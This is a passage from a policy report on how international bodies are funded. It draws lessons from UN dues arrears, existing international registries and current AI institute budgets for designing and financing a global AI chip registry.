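The usual protection against late payment is a working capital fund, a reserve that the body draws on and then refills when dues arrive. The IAEA has proposed increasing its fund to one-twelfth of its regular budget, which EU members support, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026). One-twelfth would be about €37 million, less than a third of what members owed in May 2026. The hypothetical body also began with a fund of one-twelfth of its budget, but it would have needed $8 million, or four months of spending, to get through the year without cuts.

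Reserves can't replace the dues of a member that refuses to pay, so many bodies also have penalties. The UN suspends a member's vote in the General Assembly once its debt reaches two years of dues, so a large debtor can keep its vote by paying just enough to stay below that limit. The US owes $4.26 billion, which a rough calculation from current budgets puts close to two years of its dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping. Venezuela has lost its vote over a debt of about $38 million, but UN officials do not expect it to pay, because of sanctions and its own financial problems. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) calls on members to find new ways to hold debtors accountable.

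A ceiling on any one member's share limits how much a single state can withhold. The ceiling works best when that state's legislature accepts it. The United States owes 26.15% of the UN's peacekeeping costs, but in 1994 Congress capped US payments at 25%. On the $5.1 billion peacekeeping budget for 2026–2027, that difference would add about $59 million a year to US arrears to the UN.

Multi-year pledges make planning easier if the donor keeps them. The United Kingdom has pledged £850 million to the Global Fund for 2026–2028, 15% less than before, but the fund can plan for that amount. A pledge without a payment schedule, like China's to the WHO, is much harder to budget around. Fees reduce a body's dependence on governments, and several registries rely heavily on them.

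### Curl's five principles

One of Curl's five principles for funding an AI organisation is that members who benefit more should pay more, as in the World Trade Organization, which charges in proportion to trade. Under a similar formula for joint research, Italy would pay more than Germany towards CERN, because Italians make up 16.1% of its personnel and Germans 9.3%. The recent defaults do not test this idea well, because the UN and the FAO set dues mainly by ability to pay. For a compute registry, charging states by the number of chips they register would give them a reason to hide chips. Basing dues on manufacturers' sales records would weaken that incentive.

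Curl also wants a body to be flexible with members who cannot pay and to penalise those who will not. In 2011, during its debt crisis, Greece would have had to choose between paying its CERN fees and funding its own research institutes, so CERN suspended the fees for a time. The recent record supports this distinction, but flexibility depends heavily on reserves. The UN began 2026 with none, so it could not have afforded to excuse many members. Curl's suggested penalties include cutting off a debtor's access to reports or meetings, which might matter more to a wealthy state than losing its vote.

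An international body's core work should be able to survive the loss of all voluntary money. The WHO did not meet this standard, and its staff and disease programmes suffered severely. Its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told its executive board in February 2026 that the position would have been far worse if members had not already agreed to raise their dues, according to Webdunia's *भीषण धन कटौती से लड़खड़ा रही वैश्विक स्वास्थ्य प्रणाली, WHO ने दी चेतावनी* (2026). The WHO wants dues to cover half of its budget eventually.

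But this principle would not have protected the UN, which failed to collect 23% of its assessed contributions for 2025. That shortfall was proportionally about as large as the 21% cut to the WHO's planned budget. Unpaid mandatory dues remain a debt that a later government may pay, and the UN recovered some of its money in September 2026. A stricter test would be whether core work could continue for a year without voluntary money or any payment from the largest member.

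Curl expects mandatory dues to give a body more independence too. He notes that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare Covid-19 an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. But states can also use dues as leverage. While the United States was withholding its payments to the UN, its ambassador said the days of "blank checks" were over, and its delegates pressed for further reforms.

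For earmarked gifts, Curl recommends rules proposed by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, which would require a minimum number of donors for each project, limit any donor's share of a programme and define in advance which conditions are acceptable. Limiting a donor's share can reduce a programme's funding. Suppose one donor would give $75 million and others $25 million. With a 40% limit, the first donor could give only about $16.7 million, so the programme would start with about $41.7 million instead of $100 million. If that donor later left, the programme would have $25 million either way. The cut would be smaller under the limit, and fewer staff would lose their jobs, but only because the programme had hired fewer people to begin with.

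Curl suggests that an AI organisation earn part of its own income, for example by charging about 45 AI companies about $200,000 each for audits. That would raise about $9 million a year, enough for a secretariat the size of the Wassenaar Arrangement's but only about a tenth of the OPCW's budget. The income would depend on governments passing laws that require the audits. Legislatures could repeal those laws, but a company would find it harder to withhold a fee than a large state does to withhold dues.

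### The case for starting with voluntary money

Voluntary funding lets willing states begin without waiting for everyone else. Curl acknowledges this advantage, noting that governments set up national AI safety institutes and shared information without first agreeing on a common budget. The ISSB also started this way, with pledges from host cities and donors. By contrast, UN members spent almost three months in late 2025 negotiating a budget for an existing organisation.

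Each year of delay in starting a compute registry adds unregistered chips that someone must trace later. A few governments or foundations could pay for a pilot that registers chips at the factory within months. If the pilot failed, they would lose a few million dollars, and no other state would owe anything.

The WHO's experience shows the risk of relying on voluntary money once other work depends on it. A registry could avoid this by deciding before it opens when it will switch to assessed contributions. Donors could pay several months of running costs into a reserve at the start, so that if one withdrew before the switch, the registry would have time to replace it or hand over its records safely. Voluntary money could still pay for work that can stop without damaging the register, such as one-off reports, where Curl thinks it is most acceptable.

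### When the largest payers also have the most chips

The United States and China would probably be the largest contributors to a global registry and would hold many of the chips it recorded. Either could respond to an unwelcome finding by withholding both money and information. Curl warns that any decision that seems to favour one is likely to upset the other.

A small registry is more secure than an inspectorate if its largest contributors stop paying, even with the same formula for dues. If two states together paid 45% of the dues, as two do at the IAEA, and both stopped, the other members would have to pay 82% more to keep the same budget. They would need an extra $2.25 million a year for a secretariat costing $5 million, but about €37 million for a body the size of the OPCW, which would probably have to cut inspections while they negotiated.

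Replacing the information would be much harder. If a registry cut off a debtor state's access to its records, that state would have a reason to stop reporting its chips, so Curl's penalty could reduce the registry's coverage. Suspending a vote is safer if the duty to report continues. The test-ban commission suspended the United States' vote over unpaid dues in 2007, but its monitoring network kept growing.

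Members could also agree that manufacturers must report directly to the registry, whether or not their governments have paid. This would keep the data coming in during a dispute over dues, but probably not after a withdrawal. A state that left could forbid its companies to report, and if it were home to a leading chip designer, the registry would lose track of many new chips in other countries as well.

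## What existing international registries cost to run

Several international registries already record ownership or identity, and they cost far less to run than inspectorates. A carbon trading registry spent about €1.3 million a year shortly before it closed, and the foundation that runs a global numbering system for companies spends about $19 million a year. Registries cost less partly because they keep records and leave most of the checking to others.

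### Four registries

A bank that lends money for an aircraft needs to know that nobody else has an earlier claim on it. The Cape Town Convention, a treaty adopted in 2001, set up an online registry of such claims on aircraft, helicopters and engines, called the International Registry of Mobile Assets. It identifies each object by manufacturer, model and serial number. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, supervises the registry, and Aviareto, a contractor in Ireland, runs it. When the registry launched in March 2006, FlightGlobal described Aviareto as an 80:20 joint venture led by the technology company SITA. Aviation Finance's *Irish-based International Registry of Mobile Assets contract renewed for five more years* names the other partner as Enterprise Ireland, a state agency, and reports that the registry has reached one million registrations.

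The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) ran the International Transaction Log for the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for richer countries and let them trade units of carbon. Each country kept its own registry, and the log checked every transaction the registries proposed. With little trading left, members decided in November 2025 to close the log on 31 March 2026.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company anywhere in the world. The G20 called for it after regulators struggled during the 2008 financial crisis to work out which firms owed money to which. Companies get their codes from accredited issuers, many of them private firms. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), founded in 2014, oversees the issuers and publishes the combined database.

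The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the internet's central records. It maintains the list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr, hands out large blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries, and records the technical values that let devices communicate. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, pays for this work, and an affiliate carries it out.

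| | Aircraft registry | Carbon transaction log | Company identifiers (GLEIF) | Internet records (IANA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Since 2006 | 2024–2025 | 2025 | July 2025–June 2026 |
| Records | More than 1 million registrations | Holdings in 39 connected registries | Nearly 3 million active codes | About 1,400 top-level domains, plus addresses and technical values |
| Yearly changes | – | 5,105 transactions | Every code is due for renewal | – |
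| Staff | – | 4 posts budgeted | 65 | 24.6 budgeted |
| Yearly cost | – | About €1.3 million spent (estimate) | $19.2 million spent | $12.1 million budgeted |
| Build cost | – | – | $3.3 million for software in use | – |
| Who pays | Users, for each registration | States, by an agreed scale | Companies, through issuers | ICANN, from domain fees |
| Cost per record | Fee of roughly $100 | About €260 per transaction (estimate) | About $6.40 per code (estimate) | About 3 cents per domain name (estimate) |
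| How errors come to light | Searches by lenders and buyers, complaints | Automatic checks and comparison of holdings | Issuers' checks, quality tests | Service targets, outside audits |

A dash means that no reliable figure was available. The carbon log's yearly cost is based on UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2025), which records €2.22 million spent in the 20 months to August 2025. GLEIF's cost is the sum of the staff, other operating and depreciation expenses in its *Annual Report 2025*. IANA's budget comes from ICANN's *IANA FY26 Operating Plan and Budget* (2025), and its cost per record is that budget divided by the more than 350 million domain names that depend on the central list. Dividing the budget by the number of top-level domains instead gives more than $8,000 each.

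These totals also cover only the international body, which is a small part of each system. The carbon log's budget excludes the 38 national registries connected to it, and IANA's excludes the regional registries and the companies that sell domain names.

### Why the number of records matters so little

GLEIF's database has about 2,000 times as many entries as IANA's list of top-level domains, yet IANA's budget is nearly two-thirds of GLEIF's spending. Much of IANA's cost comes from keeping the list reliable. If the list failed or somebody tampered with it, websites and email could stop working worldwide, so IANA needs enough specialists to keep the service running whether the list has a thousand entries or ten thousand.

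Computing can be a small part of a registry's costs, as it was for the carbon log. Contractors and consultants accounted for 44% of the log's spending and staff for 41%. The cloud platform was expected to take 11% of the contractors' share in 2025. If that proportion held for the whole 20 months, the platform cost about €65,000 a year, or 5% of the total. Managing the cloud service cost three times as much as the platform, and the help desk nearly twice as much. The desk handled about 330 requests in the year to September 2025, roughly one for every 15 transactions.

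GLEIF's costs break down similarly. Its staff cost $11.4 million in 2025. Purchased computer services, leased machines, and depreciation on software and equipment came to about $2.6 million, or 13% of its spending, while travel and entertainment cost $1.1 million. The purpose-built software on its books originally cost $3.3 million, most of which GLEIF has written off.

A larger database therefore adds little to a registry's running costs unless more records also mean more questions, disputes and corrections. Cutting the workload does not save much quickly either. The carbon log's budgeted posts fell from seven in 2018–2019 to four in 2024–2025 as trading declined, according to UNFCCC's *Programme budget for the biennium 2026–2027* (2025). But in its last full year of operation, when it handled about 14 transactions a day, the log still needed a secure system, a backup site and a help desk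 open from Sunday evening to Friday midnight.

Posts at registries can be expensive. GLEIF's full cost per post was about $296,000 in 2025, at the top of the $200,000–300,000 range estimated earlier for professional staff in Geneva or Vienna. The carbon log spent about €330,000 a year per budgeted post. IANA budgets $492,000 per post, more than the test-ban commission's $410,000, although IANA has no monitoring stations to maintain. IANA's affiliate budgets an average of about $319,000 per post for pay and benefits alone, and outside professional services are extra. A small, highly reliable registry that hires scarce engineers should expect to pay more per post than a typical secretariat.

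The number of posts can stay low, though. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) says that the affiliate plans to have 23.5 posts in the year starting July 2026, with 19 dedicated to its core operations.

### Who pays, and why they do

The aircraft registry charges roughly $100 to register claims on one aircraft or engine, and smaller sums for searches. The treaty's rules on aircraft require fees to cover the reasonable costs of setting up, running and supervising the registry, so ICAO's other members do not subsidise it. The fee is trivial for an aircraft worth tens of millions of dollars, and it protects the lender because a registered claim generally takes priority over an unregistered one. A bank that does not register may rank behind other creditors if the airline goes bankrupt.

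Companies pay for LEIs because they often cannot do business without one. Since 2018, EU rules have barred investment firms from trading for clients that lack a required LEI. Since May 2025, the Bank of England has required LEIs for payments between financial institutions in its high-value payment system. GLEIF's fee income rose by 15% in 2025, to $18.6 million, and it received no assessed contributions from governments that year.

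That income depends on a few payers. Issuers based in Europe brought in 81% of it, and four of them accounted for about 40% of the worldwide total. But GLEIF bills its issuers every quarter and reports no material losses from unpaid fees. An issuer that stopped paying would risk its accreditation and business, whereas a large state risks much less by withholding its dues.

States paid for the carbon log through fees set by a scale agreed in advance. A country's share did not depend on how much it used the log. Japan's share was 15%, for example, although its registry proposed no transactions in the year to September 2025. Even so, members paid $11.2 million and €28.5 million in fees between 2007 and 2023, only about 1% less than they owed.

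The log collected more money than it needed. By August 2025 it had $5.5 million unspent, enough for about three and a half years at its recent rate of spending, and members had paid no fees for 2024 or 2025. The IAEA has proposed a reserve of only one month's budget, while GLEIF holds about half a year's spending in cash. Small registries can hold such large reserves because even several years of costs are a minor expense for their members.

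A reserve also pays for an orderly closure. UNFCCC (2025) reports that members approved €615,000, close to half a year's normal spending, to wind down the log and archive its records. The alternative was to keep using software that needed substantial new investment. A registry's founders should set aside money for its closure, since ownership records may be needed long after the last transaction.

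### Keeping a record and checking it

A registry can process every entry correctly and still contain false information. In the year to September 2025, the carbon log rejected no transactions, and its records matched those of the national registries every time it compared them. The average transaction took 1.1 seconds. The software could detect when two countries claimed to hold the same unit, or when units were issued above the agreed limit.

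The log recorded units accurately, but it could not show whether a unit represented a real cut in emissions. Many units came from projects in developing countries, where private auditors paid by the project developers had to judge whether the cuts were genuine. In 2016, researchers led by Germany's Öko-Institut concluded that 85% of the projects they examined were unlikely to have produced cuts that were both additional and not overstated.

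Both parties to a deal have to consent electronically before a claim appears in the aircraft registry, but under the treaty the registrar has no duty to check whether the consent was valid. Lenders and buyers search the registry before they commit money, so they have good reason to notice a suspicious entry. ICAO's *Regulations and Procedures for the International Registry* provides for complaints, liability and insurance. A registry that people rely on for money or security may have to insure itself against its own mistakes.

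LEI issuers check what a company reports against official business registers, and they check again at each yearly renewal. They commonly charge tens of dollars a year for this, while GLEIF's own cost is about $6.40 per LEI. If the average price were $50 and every company renewed, companies would pay about $150 million a year, nearly eight times what GLEIF spends. Many companies do not renew once the transaction that required the code is over, so their entries go out of date.

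IANA reported missing four of its 64 service targets for domain names in December 2025. All four concerned emails that should have gone out within a minute, and a software bug delayed some of them by more than 16 hours. IANA (2026) also reports that outside auditors found no exceptions in sixteen consecutive audits of the cryptographic key that protects the central list. A committee that reviewed IANA's work on internet addresses found that it met nearly all of its targets in 2025, according to CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025* (2026). Such checks show that IANA processes requests promptly and correctly, but not who is behind a website. A study commissioned by ICANN and published in 2010 found that less than a quarter of domain owners' contact records were fully accurate.

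The cost of a check rises steeply with what it has to establish. Software can compare two entries for almost nothing, but comparing an entry with an outside document takes a person's time, and visiting a site takes a team. If a post costs $250,000 a year and its holder works 220 days, a day of checking costs about $1,140, as much as GLEIF spends on about 180 codes in a year. The OPCW's verification budget works out at about €158,000 per inspection, as calculated earlier.

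Governments have to check registers of dangerous materials themselves rather than leave this to lenders or customers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which argues for national registers of advanced AI models, describes several US examples. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins must report what they hold, who has access to it and how they protect it. Inspectors confirm the reports, and the government runs background checks on key staff. The US nuclear regulator keeps a register of products containing nuclear material and regularly inspects their manufacturers. A registry of AI chips would need some of this checking if governments wanted to rely on it for security.

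### The US register of company owners

The United States tried to build a very large ownership register, then abandoned most of it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to name the people who ultimately owned or controlled them, to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. Most larger companies were exempt because they already reported to other authorities. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, began collecting reports in January 2024.

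FinCEN expected the computer system to cost roughly $70 million to build and $25 million a year to maintain. It also expected about 32.6 million companies to report in the first year, so maintenance would cost less than a dollar per company. It estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report and one with a complicated structure about $2,615. The estimated total for all companies was $22.7 billion in the first year, more than 200 times what the government would spend on the system, and $5.6 billion in each later year.

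Business groups sued, and courts suspended the reporting duty several times from December 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, although the system had already been built to handle them. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, and these were well under 1% of the companies originally covered.

FinCEN also started collecting reports for the register before it had settled on a way to verify them, a weakness that more money for computers would not have solved. A money launderer could lie or not file at all, so opponents could argue that the law imposed most of its costs on honest business owners of no interest to the police.

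A chip registry would burden far fewer people. If 10,000 owners (an illustrative number) each spent $2,615 on their first report, the total would be about $26 million, roughly a thousandth of FinCEN's estimate. Most owners would be large companies that already keep inventories of such expensive equipment. But the burden would grow quickly if the registry covered small buyers or required a report for every short rental. The registry's founders should estimate owners' costs as well as its own, because owners' costs are more likely to provoke opposition.

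### What a chip registry could copy

Permanent serial numbers are the easiest feature to copy. An aircraft engine keeps its number when it moves to another aircraft or country, so lenders can track it. Chips need the same kind of number, and most already have one.

The registry could also use LEIs to identify chip owners instead of inventing its own codes. Many large companies already have them, and the database includes information on parent companies, which matters for export rules that depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. GLEIF operates in both the United States, where it has a subsidiary, and China, where it opened an office in 2025. But its data on parents mostly follow accounting rules. They show which company consolidates another's accounts and may not reveal the person who secretly controls a shell company, so the chip registry would still have to investigate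 suspicious buyers.

A registry's central body can stay small if it deals with only a small number of intermediaries. IANA deals with five regional registries for internet addresses, and GLEIF with its accredited issuers, so neither has to serve millions of customers directly. Chip manufacturers could play a similar role for new chips. This would not help much with resales, which may involve thousands of sellers, unless large dealers and cloud providers also reported on behalf of their customers.

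Fees work best when the payer needs the registry's service at the time. An airline's lender pays because it wants its claim on the aircraft recorded before it releases the loan. A chip registry could charge the manufacturer at registration, before the chip passes to owners who are harder to find. Annual fees, like those charged by issuers of Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs), would bring steadier income but would regularly give owners a reason to let their entries lapse.

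IANA's narrow mandate is also worth copying. The affiliate that runs it only applies policies that other groups have agreed. When one group warned in 2026 against expanding into policy work, the affiliate replied that it shared the concern. A chip registry that only recorded transactions, and left decisions on access and penalties to its members, would need fewer lawyers and diplomats and might be able to serve rival states more easily.

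### Where chips are different

Existing registries benefit because owners want to be listed. A lender that does not register can lose its priority, a company without an LEI may be unable to trade, and a top-level domain missing from IANA's list is unreachable for most people. An unregistered chip works as well as a registered one, so an owner with something to hide loses nothing by not registering it.

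Members could create some of the missing incentive to register. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring businesses that use advanced AI models to check that the models are registered, which would make unregistered models harder to sell. For chips, manufacturers could refuse repairs and software updates to unregistered owners, and banks that accept chips as security for loans could insist on registration. These measures would lead ordinary companies that had neglected the paperwork to register, but they would be less effective against smugglers who have spare parts or states that have their own engineers.

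Chips are also easier to move unnoticed than aircraft. An airliner carries registration marks, lands at airports that log its arrival and needs regular maintenance by licensed engineers, all of which leave records to compare with the registry. Chips can cross a border in a mislabelled box, and new owners can install them in a building that outsiders never enter, so a record of their last sale may be wrong within a week. Location signals can help, but somebody has to investigate when a chip stops sending them.

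Keeping a compute registry secret would also prevent outsiders from checking its entries. Anyone can search the LEI database or look up a top-level domain, so banks, researchers and competitors find mistakes at no cost to the registry. Only the compute registry's staff and a few officials could review a confidential list of data centres. If it published company names and totals but withheld locations, it would keep some of this outside help.

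That list would also be a target for theft. In January 2011 the European Commission suspended transactions in the EU's carbon registries after thieves had taken about two million emission allowances, worth nearly €30 million, from accounts in several countries. Thieves could use a list of the world's AI chips to find far more valuable goods, and a hostile state could use it to choose targets for spying or sabotage. The carbon log spent about €47,000 a year on security audits and tests of its backup systems, assuming its 2025 proportions applied throughout. Protecting a chip registry would cost far more. Besides guarded systems and screened staff, it would need people watching for intruders day and night. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, or $1.25 million a year at $250,000 each, almost as much as the whole carbon log cost.

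## What governments have committed to AI bodies so far

Governments pay for several bodies that study or test AI, and most of the known money goes to national institutes. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about £66 million a year. The office that coordinates UN work on digital technology, including AI, has a regular budget of about $1.6 million. None of these bodies exists to record who owns AI chips.

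### A UN panel "within existing resources"

In August 2025 UN members created a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for both. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish one report a year on existing research. Governments, companies and other groups then discuss the report at the Dialogue, which lasts up to two days. Neither body may deal with military AI, so the panel could not report on armed forces' use of compute.

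UN members gave neither body a budget. They asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources and mandates", and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. These contributions have to be public. Members can reconsider the arrangement at a review in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

Both bodies therefore run on borrowed staff and facilities. The UN's technology office, the ITU and UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) provide the panel's secretariat, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside an AI conference that the ITU was already holding. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. Several organisations share the cost of this work, so the UN's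 regular budget shows only part of that cost.

At the February 2026 *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a reporter pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the Dialogue, and asked how it could support the panel. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find the money because the whole world had an interest in the panel's work.

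Little public information is available about gifts. For the 2026 Dialogue, the UN lists four contributors that helped people from developing countries attend: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. The list doesn't include amounts or cover the panel's own meetings.

The panel met in person in Madrid in April 2026, less than three months before its preliminary report was due. Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs, told the General Assembly in June that the meeting had been crucial and asked states to keep funding such retreats, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). He did not name a sum. At the IPCC's standard rate of CHF 4,000 per journey, bringing all 40 members together would cost only CHF 160,000, excluding the venue.

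The members' time is worth much more. Bengio said that most of them attended two or three meetings a week while preparing the report. If each member gave one working day a week all year, they would do the work of eight full-time staff. At $250,000 per post, those staff would cost $2 million, more than the technology office's regular budget. The resolution provides no pay for the members, so they or their employers bear the cost.

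Donated time can also raise doubts about independence. Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, also describes UN agencies competing for mandates as donations shrink. Governments did not want the technology office to run the secretariat alone, so they drew on several agencies. This avoided the cost of a new secretariat but left the panel dependent on agencies that are often rivals.

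### The UN technology office

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat. UN members agreed to create such an office in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. That November, the Secretary-General requested $2,691,700 for its first year. He wanted to move six posts from voluntary funding to the regular budget and create ten new ones.

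A committee of budget experts, the ACABQ, examines such requests before states decide on them. Its *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) supported moving the six posts but opposed all ten new ones. Five UN groups already coordinated work on technology or related subjects, and the committee wanted a clearer account of what the new office would add. It recommended a phased approach, in which the office would start small and members would reassess its needs in the next budget.

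The committee also examined very small sums. It cut the office's travel and consultancy money by a tenth, and opposed $24,500 for issuing a report in six languages and $7,600 for utilities and maintenance in Geneva. It thought existing budgets could cover both.

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly approved $1,543,000 for the office, 57% of the request. According to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, the Assembly followed the committee's guidance and funded the six existing posts but none of the new ones. That is about $257,000 per post, within the range estimated earlier for professional staff in Geneva or Vienna.

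The Assembly approved about $4.6 million, or 55%, of the roughly $8.5 million that the Secretary-General had requested to carry out the Pact for the Future, the larger agreement that includes the Global Digital Compact. IISD reported that he received $2.9 million, but that figure leaves out $1.7 million that the Assembly approved for the Compact in a separate paragraph. The $1.7 million includes the technology office's money.

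In the same set of decisions, members created seven new posts for political affairs and 16 to carry out work for the Human Rights Council. The technology office had to compete with those subjects for posts, and states were less convinced that it needed more people.

The first-year request also understated the cost of the full office because it assumed that half of the new posts would be vacant during 2025. The Secretary-General expected to need $3,436,900 in 2026. The difference in staff costs between the two years implies that the ten new posts would have cost about $1.7 million a year once filled. A registry's founders should likewise publish the cost of a fully staffed year, since members who approve only the first-year figure may be surprised by the higher cost in the second year.

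The office did not grow in 2026. The Secretary-General requested $1,898,500 for it in May 2025, then reduced this to $1,611,800 as he cut spending across the organisation, according to United Nations budget documents. That December, a draft of the UN General Assembly's *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) refused the office one junior post. It also asked the Secretary-General to absorb the cost of new mandates within existing resources "where appropriate". The office's 2026 budget is therefore probably close to $1.6 million, less than half what he had forecast two years earlier. It may spend even less, because the UN has been short of cash.

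Starting small was reasonable because the technology office's role was uncertain, but members had not agreed on what would trigger the next phase. The interim ozone fund could grow when more countries joined the treaty. The technology office had only the prospect of a reassessment, which came during a financial crisis. Other new posts fared worse. The Secretary-General's revised budget for 2026 removed all of the $1.06 million he had proposed for an envoy for future generations.

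The main benefit of regular funding was financial security. The office's predecessor received $5.27 million in voluntary contributions between January 2021 and November 2024, or about $1.4 million a year. The EU and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private donor, supplied 62% of the total. The six posts now depend on UN members paying their dues instead of on those two donors.

### Budgets of the national institutes

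Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. The British institute is among the best funded, with a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff by 2025. British spending reviews set departments' budgets for several years at a time, which gives the institute a firmer basis for planning than a yearly budget would.

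The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has much less, about $15 million for fiscal 2026 according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Congress provided up to $10 million of that. The rest is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund, so about a third of the center's money for the year is temporary.

For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $27 million for the center, with $11 million for existing work and $16 million for expansion. The extra money would pay for faster testing of advanced models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that the center would need about three times the requested amount to do everything the administration has asked it to do.

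The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could also give it more money without waiting for Congress. The agency has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and its managers have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. They could increase the center's funding quickly but could also move money elsewhere, so a multi-year appropriation would protect the center better.

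The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, both studies models and enforces the EU's AI law. It had more than 125 staff in 2025. At $250,000 per post, a staff of that size would cost about $31 million a year. This estimate is rough because salaries and overheads in Brussels may differ from those in Geneva and Vienna.

In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute. Singapore had committed S$50 million in 2022 to a university research centre that it later designated as its AI safety institute. Japan placed its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea placed its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Because both hosts are existing public agencies, the institutes' own budgets may not show their full cost.

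The table keeps requests, approvals and announcements apart. None of the figures shows what a body actually spent.

| Body | Amount | Status | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No budget of its own | Borrowed staff and voluntary contributions | From 2025 |
| UN technology office | $1.54 million | Approved | 2025 |
| UN technology office | $1.61 million | Requested | 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Budget | 2025 |
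| CAISI | About $15 million | Available, including part of a loan | Fiscal 2026 |
| CAISI | $27 million | Requested | Fiscal 2027 |
| EU AI Office | About $31 million a year | Estimated from staff numbers | 2025 |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Announced | Five years from 2024 |
| Singaporean institute | S$50 million | Announced for its host centre | From 2022 |

Britain's institute has more than 50 times the regular budget of the UN technology office, and CAISI has about nine times as much. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because the bodies do different work. Testing advanced models requires a lot of computing power and engineers AI companies also want to hire. The UN office mostly coordinates other agencies and organises discussions, which costs far less.

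Governments that can afford these institutes could also afford a small international secretariat. One the size of the Wassenaar Arrangement's would cost about C$5 million a year, according to the earlier estimate, or around 4% of what Britain spends on its institute.

The United States devotes a much smaller share of government spending to its center than Britain does to its institute, though estimates of the gap depend heavily on method. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it matched Britain's share. But the British institute's £66 million is about 0.005% of Britain's total public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion. The same share of US federal spending, about $7 trillion, would be around $350 million. The higher figure probably reflects a narrower measure of British spending or a larger budget for the British institute.

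### A network that launched without a common fund

In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not among them. The network started without a treaty, assessed contributions or a budget of its own, and each member paid for its own staff, travel and testing.

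At the network's launch, several governments and a US foundation announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but each donor kept control of its own share. The network could not have used the money to hire staff or build shared systems.

This arrangement let the institutes begin joint work quickly. It also lets a government reduce the network's capacity by cutting its own institute, and the network has no common reserve to replace the lost work. That is tolerable for joint tests and research, which can wait a few months, but not for a registry's daily corrections.

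### Proposals for a new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang gives the most detailed design in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), which proposes a treaty organisation that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help poorer countries obtain AI technology. States would first agree on a general treaty and add more specific obligations later, because a complete agreement might take many years.

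Richer members would finance a technology fund, and the organisation would jointly manage a pool of compute. Huang gives no amounts for these ideas, and they are not official Chinese commitments. They could cost far more than the secretariat, since Curl's estimates for sharing the benefits of AI are 20 times those for enforcing standards.

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a different design, an international body led by the United States with China as a member. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The article mentions no budget or formula for contributions. A body led by the United States would probably rely on it for much of its money, and the US record at the UN suggests that the country might not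 always pay, even in a leading role.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed in November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States and China did not sign. The promises cover the signatories' own conduct, and the call sets no deadlines. Someone still has to receive the alerts and pass them on, which takes staff once there are more than a few each month.

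On 23 November 2026, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. According to the United Nations, he had already pressed for a Global Fund for AI at the July Dialogue. The fund and the oversight should have separate budgets, as the ozone treaty's aid fund and secretariat do, because rich countries might support only one of them.

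A year is long enough to start a small body. UN members agreed to create the technology office in September 2024, approved its funding in December and opened it on 1 January 2025. They could move that quickly because most of the office already existed. An independent overseer would need new staff, and probably legal rights that states have not yet granted to anyone.

### Could national institutes do the job?

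There is a strong case for keeping national institutes as the main investment. They already employ technical experts, work with AI companies in their own countries and can exchange findings without waiting for a treaty. A central laboratory would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists and would repeat many of the same tests.

Some doubt that a central body would add much authority either. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* argues that the UN cannot enforce its decisions, and that its AI work would achieve little if the United States or China stopped cooperating. It also notes that the UN depends on money from member states, above all the United States. The technology office's budget history supports this concern, though the decision to start small came a year before the UN's worst cash shortage.

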